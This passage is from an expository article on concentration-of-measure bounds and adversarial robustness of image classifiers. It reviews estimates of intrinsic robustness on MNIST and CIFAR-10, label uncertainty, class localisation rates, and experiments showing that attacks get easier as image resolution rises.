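2. Split the images into two halves. In the first half, search for a set that holds at least a share α of the images and whose ε-expansion holds as few as possible.
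3. Measure the share h of the second half that lies in the expansion.
4. Compare h with α. If they are close, the theorem adds almost nothing to the errors the classifier already made.

The sphere and cube theorems depend on a class's peak density instead. For the cube:

1. Enclose all the images of one class in a region, and compute its volume V as a share of the cube.
2. Take 1/V as a minimum for the peak density U. (A class that fits into a thousandth of the cube must have a density of at least 1,000 somewhere.)
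3. Insert 1/V in the bound. If the guaranteed share of vulnerable inputs comes out at zero or below, the bound is empty.

The first version is one-sided. If a search finds a slow-growing set, this proves, apart from sampling error, that the theorem can't guarantee the attacker more than h. Finding only fast-growing sets proves nothing, because the search may have missed one that grows more slowly.

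### How concentrated small images are

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) ran the first version on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers covered the densest clusters of images with up to 75 boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Images in sparse areas have few neighbours, so this region should grow slowly.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched only half-spaces, each containing the images for which some weighted sum of pixel values falls on one side of a threshold. The expansion of a half-space is easy to compute exactly. The search tries weights based on the directions in which the images vary most, because when images are spread out along a direction, usually few of them lie just beyond the threshold.

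The table gives the share of held-out data in the expanded region. The Gaussian row is a test on artificial data with 784 independent values, for which the correct share is 26.0%.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Required size of error region | After expansion, boxes (2019) | After expansion, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 standard deviation | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
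| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The Gaussian row shows how much a search can overestimate concentration. Prescott and colleagues list three sources of error: the family of sets may not include the best one, the search may not find the best member of the family, and the sample may be too small. The first two can only make the data look more concentrated than they are. Testing on held-out images controls the third, and the half-space estimate for the Gaussian data was within one percentage point of the true value with about 1,000 samples.

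Trained networks do far worse than these limits. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.7% on clean images and 53.0% under input-specific attack at 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error region of about the same initial size that grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, the network's error rate under attack was 10.7% and the limit was 8.3%, which suggested that the network was nearly as robust as possible. The half-space results lowered the MNIST limit to 1.8% for an error region of similar size, which undermines that interpretation.

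However, an error region can expand only slightly under the ℓ∞ norm even when data is spread evenly over the cube. If the region is every input whose first value is below 0.05, a budget of 8/255 expands it from 5% to only 8.1%, not far above the 6.3% for CIFAR-10.

Real images depart from the theory much more clearly under the ℓ2 norm. If the data filled the cube evenly, the cube inequality would force any error region of 5% to grow to at least 79% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.98. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found regions that grew to only about 6.5%. On MNIST, a region of 1% grew to 4.2% at a budget of 3.16, whereas in an evenly filled cube it would grow to practically 100%.

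The difference arises because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be bright or dark together, as average brightness illustrates. A perturbation of length 0.98 can change the average of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most 4.5 brightness steps. If the values were independent and evenly spread across the brightness range, the average would vary between images with a standard deviation of only 1.3 steps, and 96% of images would be among the darkest 5% or within 4.5 steps of them. If the standard deviation is instead 30 steps, because pixels vary together, that figure falls to 6.7%.

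When a classifier's errors fill a half-space, one shared shift causes as many errors as separate perturbations for each image, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Even so, if a classifier's only errors lay in the CIFAR-10 half-space, the worst UAP at 8/255 would raise its error rate from 5.2% to 6.3%.

### Errors fall on ambiguous images

No sensible classifier would have such an error region, though. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates the problem with two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The slowest-growing error region is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, where every input clearly belongs to that class. A trained classifier gets those inputs right and makes its mistakes between the clusters.

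They therefore restrict the search to regions where people disagree about the labels. For each image, the uncertainty score is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If 60% of people call a picture a cat, its official label, and 30% call it a dog, the score is 0.7. The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label. Using human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, Zhang and Evans found an average score below 0.1 for all images, and between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust networks got wrong.

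Requiring the error region to have a score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%, for classifiers that misclassify at least 8% of clean images. The best network at the time reached 66%. Ambiguous images may therefore explain some of the gap between the limit estimated from concentration alone and the best network's accuracy, but 16 points remain unexplained.

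The 82% limit comes from a greedy search that may have missed slower-growing regions, so the true limit could be higher, although Zhang and Evans present 82% as the most robustness anyone can hope for. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. With 5% errors instead of 8%, the restriction lowered the limit at 8/255 only from 92.4% to 91.0%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, it lowered the limit more, from 91.8% to 82.9%.

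Letting a classifier decline ambiguous images improves its accuracy slightly. When one robust network skipped the 2% of test images with the highest scores, its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. A deployed system would have to estimate the scores without human labels, and in one attempt, estimates based on a network's own confidence matched human judgement poorly.

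### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the question from the other side and ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Their answer is that at least one class must be localised, with nearly all of its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is almost the reverse of what concentration of measure means.)

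In their setting, all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, well away from its surface. Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most δ even when an attacker can move each input by ε. Then some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels as that class. If the classes are equally common, every class is concentrated in such a region, though a somewhat larger share of its inputs can lie outside it.

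The safe inputs of a class are what remains of the label's region after removing a layer of thickness ε from its whole boundary. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume remains, where n is the number of input values. With n = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷.

Localisation is an easy condition to meet, even though such numbers make it sound extreme. A ball of radius 0.99 also has 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Data spread evenly over the smaller ball are therefore localised at this rate, yet are still about as spread out as data can be.

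Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are both localised and well separated. Localisation alone isn't enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Each class k needs a region S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of another class's region. The classifier then gives label k to everything within ε of S_k, leaving out the overlaps, and an attacker with budget ε causes errors on at most δ + γ of inputs. The proof relies on the separation and never uses the regions' volumes. It gives no way of finding the regions from training images.

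Their sphere example shows how a robust classifier can exist where the sphere theorem applies but guarantees nothing. Class 1 inputs are equally likely to be at any distance up to 0.1 from a point P on the sphere. Class 2 inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classifier draws its boundary at distance 0.1 from P.

An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only the 10% of class 1 inputs that lie within 0.01 of the boundary across it. In a high-dimensional space, almost all class 2 inputs are far from the boundary, near the equator relative to P. If the classes are equally common, the attacker therefore causes errors on about 5% of inputs, compared with at least 99.97% for the evenly spread class in the earlier example. This example is consistent with the theorem because class 1 has unbounded density at P, which makes the bound vacuous.

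The separated classes can be wide in some directions. In another example by Pal and colleagues, each of two classes fills a thin slab through the middle of a cube, and the slabs cross at right angles. A classifier can keep its error rate under attack to little more than 2ε in any number of dimensions.

People recognise photographs reliably despite small changes, and certified defences have had some success on standard datasets. Pal and colleagues infer from this that natural images are probably localised. The argument is indirect, since they did not measure the volume of any class of photographs.

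### Measuring localisation as resolution rises

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose correction to the cube bound appeared earlier, made the direct measurement. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and comparing them with larger photographs changes the subject matter as well as the resolution. The team therefore shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes. They used three datasets:

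- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes;
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

For each class, they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its images vary from most to least. They then fitted the smallest box with sides along these directions that held every image. The localisation rate is

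λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The volume is then exp(−λn), and exp(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, where 1 is the full brightness range. The table gives the average rate over the classes, followed by the rate for a box around the whole dataset.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 / 0.43 | 1.34 / 0.90 | 1.82 / 1.35 | 2.91 / 2.31 |
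| Food-30 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 1.17 / 0.96 | 1.53 / 1.26 | 2.27 / 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 / 1.17 | 1.66 / 1.53 | 2.02 / 1.87 | 2.70 / 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side shrinks from 0.45 of the brightness range at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. The volume would fall exponentially with the number of values if λ stayed constant, and it falls even faster because λ rises.

### Inserting the rates in the cube theorem

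The peak density of a class is at least exp(λn), so the cube theorem can guarantee at most

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)),

where γ is the mean squared change per value. Once λ exceeds πγ by a tiny margin, the expression is negative and the bound is empty. In the experiments, γ was usually between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so πγ was at most about 0.0003. The lowest rate for any class, 0.66 for pictures of pizza at 32 by 32, is about 2,000 times as large.

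A larger budget doesn't rescue the bound. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a pattern that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 12.2. The threshold then works out as follows:

1. γ = 12.2² / 150,528 ≈ 0.00099.
2. πγ ≈ 0.0031.
3. The denominator, 2π × 12.2 ≈ 77, raises the threshold by ln(77)/150,528, or only 0.00003.

A rate of about 0.003 is therefore enough to empty the bound. At the more common budget of 10/255, the threshold is about 0.005.

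This reflects a limit of the theorem more than a property of photographs. A rate of 0.003 corresponds to a box with sides of 0.997. A class would reach that rate if its pixel values merely stayed about 0.4 of a brightness step away from pure black and pure white. Inputs spread evenly over this slightly smaller cube are hardly any safer than inputs spread over the full one. Rescaling the smaller cube to full size and applying the theorem again gives nearly the original guarantee, provided that the label covers no more than half of the cube. An empty bound therefore doesn't settle whether the images are robust, and robustness has to come from something else, such as separation between the classes.

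### How far to trust the boxes

The fitted boxes give a rough estimate of a class's volume. A 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 values, and a class needs more images than that for its box to have any volume. VegSeed has 300 per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed each image to make between 36 and 100 versions of it, giving at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device and don't treat the result as a faithful sample. The box's many short sides may therefore reflect the editing steps more than the variety of real seeds.

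A sample barely larger than the number of dimensions also makes the box too thin in some directions. For independent Gaussian data, a standard formula from random-matrix theory implies that this adds about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96 but only 0.03 at 32 by 32, so some of the rise in λ with resolution is probably an artefact. The error could be larger here because edited copies of 300 photographs are far from independent. An error in the other direction is also likely, because images probably fill only a small part of even a well-fitted box, which would make their real volume smaller than the box's.

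None of this is likely to make the bound useful. Even if every rate in the table were 80 times too high, the lowest corrected rate would still be at the threshold for 10/255. The claim that localisation strengthens with resolution is less certain.

The rates are also weak evidence about separation between the classes, because most of the localisation belongs to the dataset as a whole. At 96 by 96 pixels, VegSeed's classes have an average rate of 2.91, and all the seed photographs together have a rate of 2.31. For ResynthDB the difference is only 0.24. The small volumes mainly show that photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, whichever class they belong to. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider a direct test of separation generally intractable for real images, so they instead measured how hard trained classifiers are to attack.

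### Attacks get easier as resolution rises

They trained 192 networks, covering every combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four architectures and four defence settings. The architectures were MobileNetV3, EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top. The defence settings were no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. For each correctly classified image, they used a gradient attack to search for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. Each network's score is the mean squared error (MSE), the γ in the formula above, that was enough to cause errors on 90% of these images.

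The next table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The ℓ2 length is √(n · MSE), with n = 12,288 values at 64 by 64 and 480,000 at 400 by 400.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 | MSE at 400 × 400 | Fall in MSE | ℓ2 length at 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
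| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Higher resolution made attacks harder to see in every case, even against the best defence available. The typical change per value fell from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9 on Food-30, and from 2.2 steps to less than half a step on ResynthDB. Part of the fall on VegSeed comes from one unusually robust EfficientNet at 64 by 64, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone shows a sixfold fall.

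The perturbation's length grew with image size. If the cube theorem set the limit and the peak density stayed fixed, the length would stay the same and the MSE would fall 39-fold, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. If the larger images were enlargements with no new detail, like the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, the MSE would stay the same and the length would grow about sixfold. The measurements lie between these two cases, with ResynthDB closest to the first and Food-30 closer to the second.

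The number of values entering the network can't be the whole explanation. The CLIP-based classifier resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder received inputs of the same size at all four resolutions. Yet without a defence, its MSE on Food-30 still fell more than sixfold. Finer detail in the images may give the classifier weaker cues, or give an attacker more places to interfere. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the networks.

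Defences still helped at high resolution. On Food-30, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's MSE 23-fold at 64 by 64 and 33-fold at 400 by 400. On ResynthDB, the benefit shrank from about sevenfold to fourfold. Higher resolution tends to improve accuracy on clean images, so a high-resolution network can classify more images correctly than a low-resolution one when perturbations are very small.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, forcing a particular label takes an extra length of at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For V₀ = 1/1,000 this is 1.5 in any dimension, so it becomes negligible relative to the size of the image as the dimension grows. The result depends on the same peak density, so the measured localisation makes this bound uninformative too. In experiments on Food-30, targeted attacks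 needed 3.6 times the MSE of untargeted ones at 64 by 64 and 2.6 times at 400 by 400. The extra length grew from 1.7 to 3.2 between those sizes.

### Whether the same holds for UAPs

All these attacks were input-specific, so they only give a lower bound on the size of an effective UAP. That bound fell as resolution rose, but the smallest effective UAP may not have shrunk at the same rate.

In the earlier ball example, increasing the number of values from 10,000 to 150,528 reduces the mean squared change an attacker needs for a 50% error rate. The reduction is by a factor of 15 when each input gets its own perturbation, but only by a factor of about four when all inputs share one.

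Existing results for UAPs on different datasets don't show whether real images meet the theorems' conditions. Mummadi and colleagues' undefended network for ImageNet failed at a smaller perturbation budget than their undefended network for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet task also had more classes and the networks were different, and either could explain the result.

A direct test would again shrink the same photographs to several sizes. At each size, the tester would train the network with and without a defence, then compute UAPs using a strong search such as DM-UAP, with the same limit on the change to each pixel value. Larger input images would predictably offer little protection to the many classifiers that shrink every image to a fixed size, because an attacker can enlarge a pattern made at the network's own resolution and the shrinking step will largely restore it.
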